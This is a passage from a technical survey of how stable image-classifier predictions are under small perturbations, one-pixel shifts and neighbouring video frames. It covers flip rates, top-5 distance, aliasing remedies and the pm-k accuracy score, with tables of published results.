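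Hendrycks and Dietterich did not define a relative mFR, because they found no natural way to do so. A flip probability already measures a change in the network's predictions, so there is no error on clean images to subtract.

### Changes in the top five guesses

A network's lower-ranked guesses can shuffle while its first guess stays the same. The top-5 distance measures this. Take the list of guesses for the later frame and write down the rank that each class had in the earlier frame. If nothing has moved, the new list begins 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If the first two classes have swapped places, it begins 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. With σ(*i*) as the old rank of the class now in place *i*, the published formula simplifies to

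$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big|\,i-\min(\sigma(i),6)\,\big|$$

Each class now in the top five adds the number of places it has moved, and any old rank below fifth counts as sixth. The paper's appendix gives several examples:

| New top five, by old rank | What happened | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | The sixth class replaced the fifth | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | The first two classes swapped places | 2 |
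| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | The third class moved to first place | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | The first class dropped to last place | 5 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | The order reversed | 12 |

The formula isn't symmetric, so the distance between two frames can depend on which one comes first. If the last of the 1,000 classes moves to first place and every other class shifts down one, the distance is 9, while the distance for the reverse change is 5.

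As with the flip rate, Hendrycks and Dietterich average the distances over all compared frames, divide by AlexNet's average for the same perturbation type, and take the mean over the ten types (mT5D). ResNet-50's mT5D is 78.3, so its top five guesses improved on AlexNet's much less than its first guess did.

Neither score uses the probabilities a network assigns to its guesses. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided them because networks differ in calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two networks produce the same raw class scores, but one doubles them before converting them to probabilities. The two networks' probabilities would change by different amounts from frame to frame, but both networks would rank the classes identically and so have the same flip rate.

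The drawback is that the flip rate doesn't measure how close each decision was. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a prediction can flip only if the winning class's lead in raw score is no larger than the change in its own score plus the largest change in any other class's score. If the winner leads by 3 points and no score moves by more than 1, the label cannot change. A low flip probability can therefore mean that a network's scores barely move or that its winning class usually has a large lead.

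### Results that differ from ImageNet-C

Common networks were surprisingly unstable. In the scale sequences, ResNet-18 changed its top prediction in 15.6% of adjacent frame pairs, or almost five times over 30 steps.

ResNet-18 makes fewer errors than VGG-19 on corrupted images, but its predictions flip more often. Hendrycks and Dietterich take reversals like this as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are distinct. Splitting their published flip rates into two groups suggests a further explanation.

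| Network | mCE | mFR | Average flip rate, noise, blur and weather | Average flip rate, geometric types | mT5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 88.9 | 66.9 | 77 | 51 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 81.6 | 65.1 | 73 | 52 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 77 | 67 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 63 | 50 | 78.3 |

VGG-19 and ResNet-18 are about equally stable under noise, blur and weather. VGG-19's whole stability advantage comes from translation, rotation, tilt and scale, none of which is in ImageNet-C. The two suites therefore give different results for these networks at least partly because they contain different image changes, not only because one measures accuracy and the other stability.

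Batch normalization made VGG-19's top prediction slightly more stable under perturbations, lowering the mFR from 66.9 to 65.1, but it made the top five predictions as a whole less stable, raising the top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich also write that it made the network more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. The second claim is true of the top-5 distance but not of the mFR.

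Some methods helped on only one suite. Two networks that process an image at several scales at once had lower mCEs than ResNet-50 (73.3 and 73.6 against 76.7) but were not noticeably more stable. Stability training, which trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and a noisy copy of it, made ResNet-50's mCE worse and its mFR one point better. Larger networks did better on both suites. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2 and an mFR of 43.2.

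The biggest relative gain came from adversarial logit pairing, an already broken defense against adversarial attacks that trains a network to give similar raw scores to a picture and an attacked copy of it. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned with it had a 41% lower mean flip probability and a 40% lower top-5 distance on Tiny ImageNet-P. The gain extended to noise, blur, weather and digital perturbations, which the method was not designed for. This is good evidence that a failed defense can still make predictions steadier, though fewer flips alone don't show that more predictions were right.

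The benefit may also not carry over to other images. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tried logit pairing on 12 network designs and tested them on neighboring frames of real videos. Some designs improved, including MobileNet-V1 by 0.8%, but the improvement was not consistent.

### Stable but wrong

A program that answers "frog" to every picture has a perfect mFR of 0, and a perfect mT5D if the rest of its ranking never changes, yet it is right on only 0.1% of ImageNet pictures. In a milder and more realistic case, a network that labels every terrier as the same breed will flip less often than one that predicts different breeds and sometimes switches between two for the same dog.

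Comparing noisy frames with the clean photograph partly prevents a model from getting a low flip rate by giving every noisy frame the same wrong label. Geirhos and colleagues found that AlexNet labels nearly every very noisy picture "bottle". Two such pictures compared with each other would show no flip, but each counts as a flip when compared with a clean picture that AlexNet labeled "dog". The other eight perturbation types lack this protection.

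A low error rate limits how often a classifier can flip. Two correct predictions for the same object always match, so every flip involves at least one mistake, and the flip probability can be at most about twice the error rate. A classifier with 1% error on the frames can therefore flip in at most about 2% of comparisons. A low flip rate does not limit the error rate, because a program that labels every image "frog" never flips but is wrong whenever the image shows something else.

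Accuracy on the same frames is easy to report alongside the flip rate, and it shows whether stable predictions are also correct. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) reports both for a large network that learned from 300 million unlabeled pictures. An earlier network labeled the clean pictures, and the new one was trained to give the same labels to altered copies. Compared with the same design without this training, accuracy on ImageNet-P frames rose from 80.4% to 85.2% and mFR fell from 27.2 to 14.2. Multiplying 14.2% by AlexNet's average flip probability gives a flip probability of roughly 2%, but the network is wrong on 14.8% of frames, so most of its mistakes must persist from one frame to the next.

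Gu and colleagues use a different score, the chance that a classifier is right on a neighboring frame given that it was right on the first:

$$R_d(f)=\mathbb{P}\big(f(d(x))=y \mid f(x)=y\big)$$

Here *d* turns one frame into its neighbor and *y* is the correct label. Pictures that a network gets wrong at the start don't count, so it gains nothing from being consistently wrong. The program that always answers "frog" still gets a perfect score, because only pictures of frogs count for it and it gets their neighboring frames right too. Detecting this requires checking the program's overall accuracy.

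The flip probability also counts corrections as faults. A network that first calls a tree frog a bullfrog and then gets it right for the rest of the sequence has one flip, while a network that answers "bullfrog" throughout has none. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), which tested models that locate buttons and other items on a computer screen, shows how much this can matter. Changing the visual style of the screen flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, but 378 became wrong and 320 became right, so accuracy hardly changed. Another type of change flipped a similar number, 726, but clearly reduced accuracy.

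Corrections, in which a wrong answer becomes right, may make up a larger share of flips when the change to the image is small. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) counts both corrections and new errors for models that answer questions about images. On one set of questions, mild corruption turned 1.79% of answers from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. Under strong corruption, the figures were 6.33% and 1.78%. ImageNet-P uses very small changes, so corrections could make up a substantial share of its flips. Its flip probability also includes changes from one wrong label to another, which leave accuracy unchanged.

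### Frame spacing and image size

Flip probabilities depend on step size. AlexNet's prediction flips on 23.53% of scale steps and 4.89% of brightness steps, but Hendrycks and Dietterich chose both step sizes, so the gap doesn't show that scale changes are inherently harder. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability makes the scores easier to combine, but a different step size could still change how two networks compare.

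For a harder test, Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest comparing each frame with the one two frames ahead, and they supply separate sequences with stronger noise. The wider spacing can raise or lower the flip rate. For the predictions cat, cat, dog, cat, cat, it gives 2 flips in 3 comparisons instead of 2 in 4. If the predictions alternate between cat and dog, the rate drops from 100% to 0%.

Image size also affects the score. Xie and colleagues tested the same network on two editions of ImageNet-P and got an mFR of 14.2 with 224-pixel images and 12.2 with 299-pixel images. In their summary, they compare 12.2 with the previous best score of 27.8, which came from 224-pixel images. They identify 14.2 as the figure for a direct comparison, which is still just over half the previous score.

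### Later use of ImageNet-P

The largest network trained on Instagram pictures that Orhan tested had the previous best score. In his comparison of two networks with the same design, adding the Instagram pictures lowered the mFR from 46.1 to 38.8 and the mT5D from 70.5 to 58.2. But the two scores don't always improve together. Between two larger networks in the series, the mFR fell from 32.7 to 29.7 while the mT5D rose from 53.7 to 53.9.

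Training on alterations similar to those in the test is a concern, as it is for ImageNet-C. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their training included changes in brightness, translation and rotation, three of the ten perturbation types. They trained the comparison network with the same alterations, so the overlap alone can't explain the difference between the two networks. *NoisyMix* (2022), which trains networks with noise, reports ImageNet-P results both with and without the noise types.

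Other researchers have dropped the division by AlexNet. *RobustART* (2021), a large comparison of network designs and training methods, averages the flip probabilities directly and negates the result so that higher is better. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) reports unnormalized flip probabilities for the geometric types. The names also vary. Zhang calls the unnormalized values flip rates, and *NoisyMix* abbreviates the mean flip rate as "mFP". For an ordinary ResNet-50, a value near 8 is an unnormalized average and a value near 58 is an mFR.

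Several papers from 2026 still measure stability but use their own image changes instead of ImageNet-P's sequences. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) studies ways to make image networks faster by processing fewer pieces of each picture. For one network, mirroring the picture changed 1.1% of predictions when the network kept all the pieces and 34.6% when it kept a quarter of them. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that output a list of numbers describing the image instead of a label. It measured how much those numbers changed and found the six models from OpenAI and Meta generally not robust.

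*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) adds a score for the share of images with at least one flip, which the mFR does not measure. Suppose a test has ten images with ten altered copies each, and ten of the 100 copies cause a flip. The flip probability is 10% however the flips are distributed, but the share of images affected is 10% if all ten flips come from one image and 100% if each image has one.

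## Prediction changes under one-pixel shifts

Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change a network's prediction, even though a person would see no difference. The translation sequences in ImageNet-P test for this, and other researchers have designed tests for shifts alone. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) found that a one-pixel shift could change the top prediction for about 30% of images. The paper also gives a figure of 6%, and the difference comes mostly from how the shifted images were made.

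### Four ways to change an image by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images. Photographs vary in size, but most of these networks take 224×224-pixel inputs, so there are several ways to make a pair of inputs that differ by a one-pixel shift.

| Protocol | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | A random square from the photograph, resized to 224×224 | The square moves one pixel diagonally |
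| Embedding in black | The photograph, with its shorter side reduced to 100 pixels, at a random place on a black background | The photograph moves one pixel |
| Embedding with inpainting | The same, but with averages of nearby photograph pixels in place of the black | The photograph moves one pixel |
| Rescaling | The same as for embedding in black | The photograph stays in place but grows by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 |

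Cropping cuts away part of the scene, and the two crops have slightly different edges. Embedding keeps the whole photograph in both images but surrounds it with a border that few real photographs have.

Their first measure is the chance that the top prediction changes. The second, mean absolute change, is the average change in the probability the network gives the first image's top class. It shows whether the top prediction changes only because two classes were nearly tied. If a network gives "terrier" 40.1% and "spaniel" 40.0%, a tiny change in probability can swap their order, but it adds little to the mean absolute change.

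The table gives the chance of a changed prediction for two network designs. PyTorch and Keras are software libraries that supply trained copies of both.

| Network | Crop, PyTorch | Crop, Keras | Black border, PyTorch | Black border, Keras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| VGG-16 | 6.2% | 5% | 18% | 11% |

ResNet-50's rate of prediction changes ranges from 6% to 29%, depending on the protocol and on which library's trained weights are used. Near-ties between classes can't explain all of these changes, because with a black border, the probability of the top class moved by an average of 8.6 percentage points for PyTorch's ResNet-50.

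Azulay and Weiss argue that the protocol matters because networks learn to ignore shifts only in images similar to their training images. Random cropping trains a network on many shifted copies, but nearly all are of well-framed photographs, which look very different from a small photograph on a black background. Most of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in centered close-ups of the face.

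Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, enlarging the embedded photographs from about 100 pixels to about 220 cut the newer networks' rate of changed predictions from about 30% to about 10%. In the second, the researchers measured how typical each test image was by how closely it resembled its ten nearest training images. Even with the crop protocol, the rate was near zero for the most typical images and close to 30% for the least typical. The 6% figure averages over all of these images, so a test set with more unusual photographs would give a higher figure.

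### Skipped pixels and aliasing

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so moving the image should simply move the layer's output, called a feature map. Some networks, including ResNet-50, end with global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions and should make the object's position irrelevant.

The reasoning fails because most networks skip pixels to save computation. A layer with a stride of 2 computes its output only at every second position. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a detector that responds only when some part of an object is exactly at its center. With a stride of 2, the detector responds only if the part is on an even pixel, so the sum over the feature map changes when the image moves by one pixel.

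This violates the condition of the sampling theorem from signal processing, which requires samples to be at least twice as frequent as the signal's fastest variation. Sparser samples turn fine detail into a false coarse pattern that depends on where the samples fall, an error called aliasing.

A detector with a broader, smoother response can tolerate skipped pixels. Let *r*(*x*) be its response at position *x*, and let $x_i$ be the positions that the network keeps. The response is "shiftable" if the kept values are enough to reconstruct all the others:

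$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

Here *B* is a fixed interpolation function. Summing over every position gives

$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

where *K* is a constant. Apart from effects at the edges, the left side stays the same when the image moves. The sum of the kept values must then stay the same too, and so must their average. Global pooling is therefore invariant to shifts when the features are shiftable, even though each kept value may change.

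Strides multiply from layer to layer. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, their product is 60, so we can expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones, as expected if strides are the cause.

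Skipping pixels can also reduce the effect of a shift. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) point out that with a total stride of 4, a four-pixel shift moves the feature map by only one place. This helps if neighboring values are similar, so that little is lost by skipping some. They compared small CIFAR-10 networks by the cosine similarity of their outputs for original and shifted images, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. Raising the total stride from 1 to 8 increased the similarity from 0.62 to 0.79 when each layer pooled over 5×5 pixels, but decreased it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61, with 2×2 pooling.

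### Blurring before skipping

The usual remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang applied this to max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. He computed the maximum at every position, blurred the result, and then sampled it by skipping positions. In his example, a signal of eight values is shifted, and values pushed off one end return at the other.

| | Original | Moved by one place |
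|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Max-pooling with stride 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 (average 0.5) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (average 1) |
| The same with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 (average 0.75) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 (average 0.75) |

The blurred outputs still differ value by value, but their averages match, as the formula for shiftable features requires.

To measure the effect on predictions, Zhang defined consistency as the chance that a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted copies of an image:

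$$\mathbb{E}_{X,h_1,w_1,h_2,w_2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(\text{Shift}_{h_1,w_1}(X))=f(\text{Shift}_{h_2,w_2}(X))\big]$$

Zhang measures consistency as the percentage of pairs in which a network gives the same top label to two copies of an image, each shifted vertically and horizontally. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, his strongest filter raised consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. The original network therefore gave different labels to 10.8% of pairs. This is compatible with the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured, because Zhang's two copies can be more than one pixel apart.

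Training a network for accuracy does little to make it more consistent than accuracy requires. When Zhang made the blur filter in a CIFAR-10 network trainable, accuracy held but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks with their own protocols and found only a modest benefit. A one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions for small embedded photographs, and up to 20% for unusual crops. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps between layers, such as setting low values to zero, which can create new fine detail after the blur. In their example, two copies of a signal, one place apart, become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0 after blurring and skipping. Both add up to 8, but if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6.

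A small CIFAR-10 network that skipped no pixels achieved perfect invariance with about 80% accuracy, similar to an ordinary version's. This approach would take far too much computation on larger images.

### Four figures for one model

*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) showed that the result depends strongly on three further choices, even when the shift is always one pixel.

In a cyclic shift, the column of pixels that leaves one side of the image reappears on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, that column disappears and a new part of the scene comes into view. To imitate the camera's movement, Shifman and Weiss resized photographs to 256×256 pixels and moved a 224×224 crop within them. They used 1,000 images in which the object stays visible in every crop.

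They also distinguished random from worst-case shifts. Let *T*(*I*, Δ) be image *I* shifted by Δ. Their two scores are

$$\text{Consistency}=\mathbb{E}_{I,\Delta}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(I)=f(T(I,\Delta))\big]$$

$$\text{Worst-case consistency}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\,\min_{\Delta}\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(I)=f(T(I,\Delta))\big]$$

An image passes the worst-case test only if none of the allowed shifts changes the output. Shifman and Weiss call this score adversarial robustness, but it doesn't measure whether the output is correct.

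The last choice is what counts as the output, which can be the class label or the most similar picture among 1,300 images of the same class, judged by the network's internal representation. Shifman and Weiss included this nearest-neighbor test because many programs use the representation for tasks other than classification.

The table shows the share of outputs that changed under realistic one-pixel shifts. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images, and OpenCLIP learned from two billion captioned images. AFC is a convolutional network designed to give the same output under any cyclic shift.

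| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Nearest neighbor, random shift | Nearest neighbor, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

Either 2.4% or 37.6% would therefore be an accurate headline figure for how often a one-pixel shift affects DINOv2.

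A random one-pixel shift changes DINOv2's label 2.4% of the time. In the worst case, where an image counts if any of the eight possible shifts (including diagonals) changes its label, the figure is 6.6% of images. If each direction changed the label independently, about 18% of images would change at least once, so the flips must be concentrated in a small group of images. Worst-case figures also grow with the number of shifts allowed. For shifts of up to nine pixels, a random shift changes DINOv2's label 4.1% of the time, and the worst-case figure is 15.8% of images.

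The nearest-neighbor test is very strict. If the collection contains two almost identical photographs, a tiny change in the representation can swap them, and a larger collection makes this more likely. All 1,300 pictures belong to one class, so a swap may not matter to a classifier. The 37.6% figure shows that DINOv2's representation moves, but it is weak evidence that the movement would harm a real application. *Same Answer, Different Representations* uses a more gradual measure for models that answer questions about images, comparing how far an image's representation moves with the distance between unrelated images. Shifting an image moved its representation by clearly less than that distance.

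Comparisons between models can also depend on which output is measured. ResNet-50 and OpenCLIP change their labels about equally often, but OpenCLIP keeps the same nearest neighbor more often. AFC's output never changes under cyclic shifts, but the worst realistic shift changes its nearest neighbor on 10.2% of images. Its perfect cyclic score therefore overstates how stable it would be with a moving camera, although AFC is still the most stable of the four models.

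Shifman and Weiss also found a way to raise the scores without retraining the network. Their method gives every 140×140 crop of the input a score from a fixed formula and classifies only the crop with the highest score. A slightly shifted photograph contains nearly all the same crops, so the method usually picks the same one. If the formula is equally likely to favor any position, the chance that some shift of up to Δ pixels changes the output is at most

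$$1-\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

for an image *n* pixels wide and a crop *k* pixels wide. With a 224-pixel image and a one-pixel shift, the limit is 9%. For DINOv2, the method cut the worst-case nearest-neighbor figure from 37.6% to 4.9%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The network's own sensitivity to shifts was the same as before. A consistency score thus describes the whole procedure, including any cropping, and not only the network. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger shifts: at nine pixels, the limit is 58%.

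### Perfect scores under cyclic shifts

Several network designs now reach 100% consistency for cyclic shifts of whole pixels. A layer with a stride of 2 can keep any of four grids of values, starting on an even or odd row and an even or odd column. An ordinary network always uses the same grid. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which picks the grid whose values are largest overall. When the image moves by one pixel, the same values land on a different grid, and APS picks that grid. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) argues that blurring and data augmentation help on average but not against every shift.

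Vision transformers need other changes too. They cut an image into square patches, which exchange information through a step called attention. According to *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023), cutting the patches has the same effect as a stride, and the labels that mark each patch's position also break the symmetry. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) replaced the parts responsible in four designs and reports 100% consistency. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gabot, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extended the adaptive approach to radar images.

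Shifts by part of a pixel are harder because they create new pixel values instead of moving the old ones. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, built a transformer that handles them. Its attention step combines information over all positions so that the shift cancels out. The transformer also enlarges the features before each nonlinear step and filters out the excess detail afterward. Michaeli and Soudry compared three versions of a transformer called XCiT-Small on ImageNet, using cyclic shifts. Worst-case accuracy here is the share of images a network labels correctly at all 169 positions of a grid. The grid spans up to 6 pixels in each direction for whole-pixel shifts and up to 3 for half-pixel shifts.

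| Version | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | Worst-case accuracy, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| With APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The ordinary version has a consistency of 91.4%, but its accuracy still drops by 11 percentage points in the worst case. With APS, no whole-pixel shift changes the prediction, so worst-case accuracy under those shifts equals clean accuracy.

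The half-pixel grid is an easy test for APS. APS gives the same answer at positions a whole number of pixels apart, so the 169 positions effectively contain only four different cases, with a whole or half-pixel shift in each of two directions. Michaeli and Soudry expect APS to lose more accuracy under arbitrary fractions of a pixel. A finer grid would show this. *UNet-AF* (2026), which applies alias-free design to networks that output images, uses steps of 0.01 pixel for one test and 0.25 pixel for its worst-case test. Michaeli and Soudry also tried realistic shifts, and their network was more accurate in the worst case than all the others they tested. Its main drawback is that training took 487 hours instead of 69.

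Consistency cannot distinguish between methods that all score 100%. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) proposes a layer that centers its sampling on the largest value in the feature map. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both this layer and APS reach 100% consistency, compared with 98.1% for blurring and 90.9% for ordinary pooling. The new layer is more accurate than APS (95.5% versus 94.5%), and both take about ten times as long to run as ordinary pooling. On images flipped top to bottom, the new layer and APS were still 100% consistent but labeled only 49.7% and 47.6% of the images correctly.

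The choice of shifts in a test also matters. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, added global average pooling to VGG-16 and tested it with shifts of up to 50 pixels. The average relative loss of accuracy fell from 0.09 to 0.05, but a regular ripple remained. They trace it to the pooling layers, whose windows realign whenever the shift is a multiple of the window size. A benchmark that used only such multiples would miss the problem.

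### Shifts and models that answer questions

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested models that answer written questions about images. They shifted each image sideways by up to 16 pixels, in steps of 4, wrapping the edges around. The table gives the share of answers that changed and the share of images with at least one changed answer. The GPT-4o and Gemini figures come from a smaller sample of 560 images.

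| Model | Answers changed | Images affected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |

The share of images affected is a worst-case score, so it depends on how many variants of each image the researchers try. Shrinking the images to 90% of their size changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, compared with 6% for shifts. Because the resizing test used only one variant per image, it also affected 8% of images, compared with 17% for shifts. A fair worst-case comparison would need the same number of variants for both.

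## Prediction changes between adjacent video frames

ImageNet-P and the one-pixel shift tests use a program to alter a photograph. In a video, the changes come from the scene and the camera, and nobody chooses their size. For example, an animal may turn its head while the camera shakes and the light shifts.

Frames that look the same to a person can differ a lot in their pixel values. Gu and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of frames taken 66 milliseconds apart. The largest change in any color value within a pair averaged 213 on the 0-to-255 scale, probably because a slight movement of an edge can turn a dark pixel bright. They take a change of 16 as a typical limit for adversarial attacks, and only 1.6% of pairs stayed within it. Tests of adversarial robustness therefore cover very few of the changes in ordinary video.

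Unstable predictions matter wherever a network processes live video. A program that assists with colonoscopies, for example, may detect a polyp in one frame and miss it in the next. According to the review *Deep learning driven colorectal polyp analysis*, researchers have tested only a few such systems for consistency over time.

### Building the two test sets

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues built two test sets from existing video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust from ImageNet-Vid and YTBB-Robust from YouTube-BoundingBoxes. They picked a random anchor frame from each video and took up to ten frames before it and ten after it. At typical frame rates, the most distant frame is about a third of a second from the anchor.

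Neighboring frames can look quite different if the camera or the object moves fast. Four expert reviewers therefore compared each neighboring frame with its anchor and checked that the label fitted both. They rejected pairs with significant motion, pairs with a significant change in background or blur, and pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. The reviewers saw one pair at a time, because people looking at a whole series of frames can miss large changes. Together, they then went over all the rejected and doubtful pairs and kept a frame only if a strict majority found it similar to the anchor.

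| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 |
| Anchors kept | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) |
| Frame pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 |
| Frame pairs kept | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) |

ImageNet-Vid has 30 classes, which are broader than ImageNet's and together include 293 of its 1,000, so an ordinary ImageNet network can be tested without retraining. If the label is "dog", any breed of dog counts as correct. A switch from one breed of terrier to another, which ImageNet-P would count as a flip, therefore doesn't affect the score.

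### The pm-k score

The name "pm-k" stands for "plus or minus *k* frames". An anchor counts as correct only if the classifier is right on every accepted frame within *k* steps of it. For *N* anchors $a_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$\text{pm-}k\ \text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x\in S_k(a_i)}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x)=y_i\big]$$

Here $S_k(a_i)$ is the anchor and the accepted frames around it, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A single wrong frame lowers the minimum to 0, so the whole set counts as a failure. With *k* = 0, only the anchor remains, so pm-0 is ordinary accuracy on the anchors. Shankar and colleagues mainly report pm-10 and the drop from pm-0 to pm-10.

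An invented example shows how pm-k differs from other scores. Four five-frame clips show a dog, and the middle frame of each is the anchor.

- Network A answers "dog, dog, dog, dog, cat" on every clip.
- Network B is right throughout three clips and answers "cat, cat, dog, cat, cat" on the fourth.
- Network C is right throughout three clips and answers "cat" throughout the fourth.

The last column gives the conditional score of Gu and colleagues, averaged over both distances from the anchor.

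| Network | Accuracy on all frames | pm-0 | pm-2 | Flip probability | Neighbor right if anchor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 100% | 75% | 12.5% | 75% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

A and B make the same number of mistakes, but A's affect every clip and B's affect only one. The two networks have the same accuracy and conditional score but very different pm-2 scores. C makes the most mistakes, but its predictions never flip, its conditional score is perfect, and its accuracy does not drop between pm-0 and pm-2. Like the flip probability, this drop does not count errors that persist through a clip, but the pm-2 score does.

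### Results for 45 classifiers

All 45 classifiers had lower accuracy on pm-10 than on pm-0. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the drops ranged from 12.6 to 20.4 percentage points. In their summary, Shankar and colleagues give median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust, but the full results in their appendix have medians of 17 and about 15.

The published version, *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2021), adds two kinds of network: CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images, and a ResNet-50 trained on whichever nearby frame it currently performed worst on, which makes pm-k the training target. The table shows results on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Its last column gives the share of correctly classified anchors with at least one misclassified frame nearby, calculated by dividing the drop by pm-0.

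| Network | pm-0 | pm-10 | Drop in points | Correct anchors with a failure nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.4% | 32.0% | 17.4 | 35% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 | 19% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 17% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the worst frames | 36.2% | 29.8% | 6.4 | 18% |
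| CLIP | 95.3% | 89.2% | 6.1 | 6% |

Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on video frames raised both accuracies by 13 points but left the drop almost unchanged, so unfamiliarity with video can't explain most of the drop. The share of correct anchors with a failure nearby (last column) fell slightly, from 22% to 19%, because the fine-tuned network had more correct anchors. On YTBB-Robust, fine-tuning helped much more, reducing the drop from 13.2 points to 9.4 and the share from 23% to 10%.

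The ResNet-50 trained on the worst frames and CLIP have nearly the same drop, but CLIP classifies 95% of anchors correctly and the ResNet-50 only 36%. A drop in pm-k, like relative mCE, should therefore be reported alongside the accuracies.

Each network is scored on its own worst frames, so different networks may fail on different images. Shankar and colleagues also scored every network on the same frames, choosing in each case the neighbor that the largest number of networks got wrong. The drop was smaller but still substantial. They also tested three object detectors, which name each object and draw a box around it. Mean average precision, the usual score for this task, fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points.

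### Comparing video with synthetic changes

Gu and colleagues trained their own networks because ordinary ImageNet networks lost an average of 27% in accuracy on the YouTube frames. They trained each of 12 designs twice, once from scratch and once starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. The 24 networks were 72.5% to 88.7% accurate on 23 classes. They trained the networks only on anchor frames and tested them with the five neighbors on each side of an anchor, at 15 frames per second.

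The conditional score uses only anchor frames that a network classified correctly, so it counts only changes from right to wrong. A simple loss of accuracy would show almost nothing, because neighboring frames are about as easy as anchors on average, and predictions that go from right to wrong roughly balance those that go from wrong to right. A relative mCE computed on such pairs would divide one number close to zero by another.

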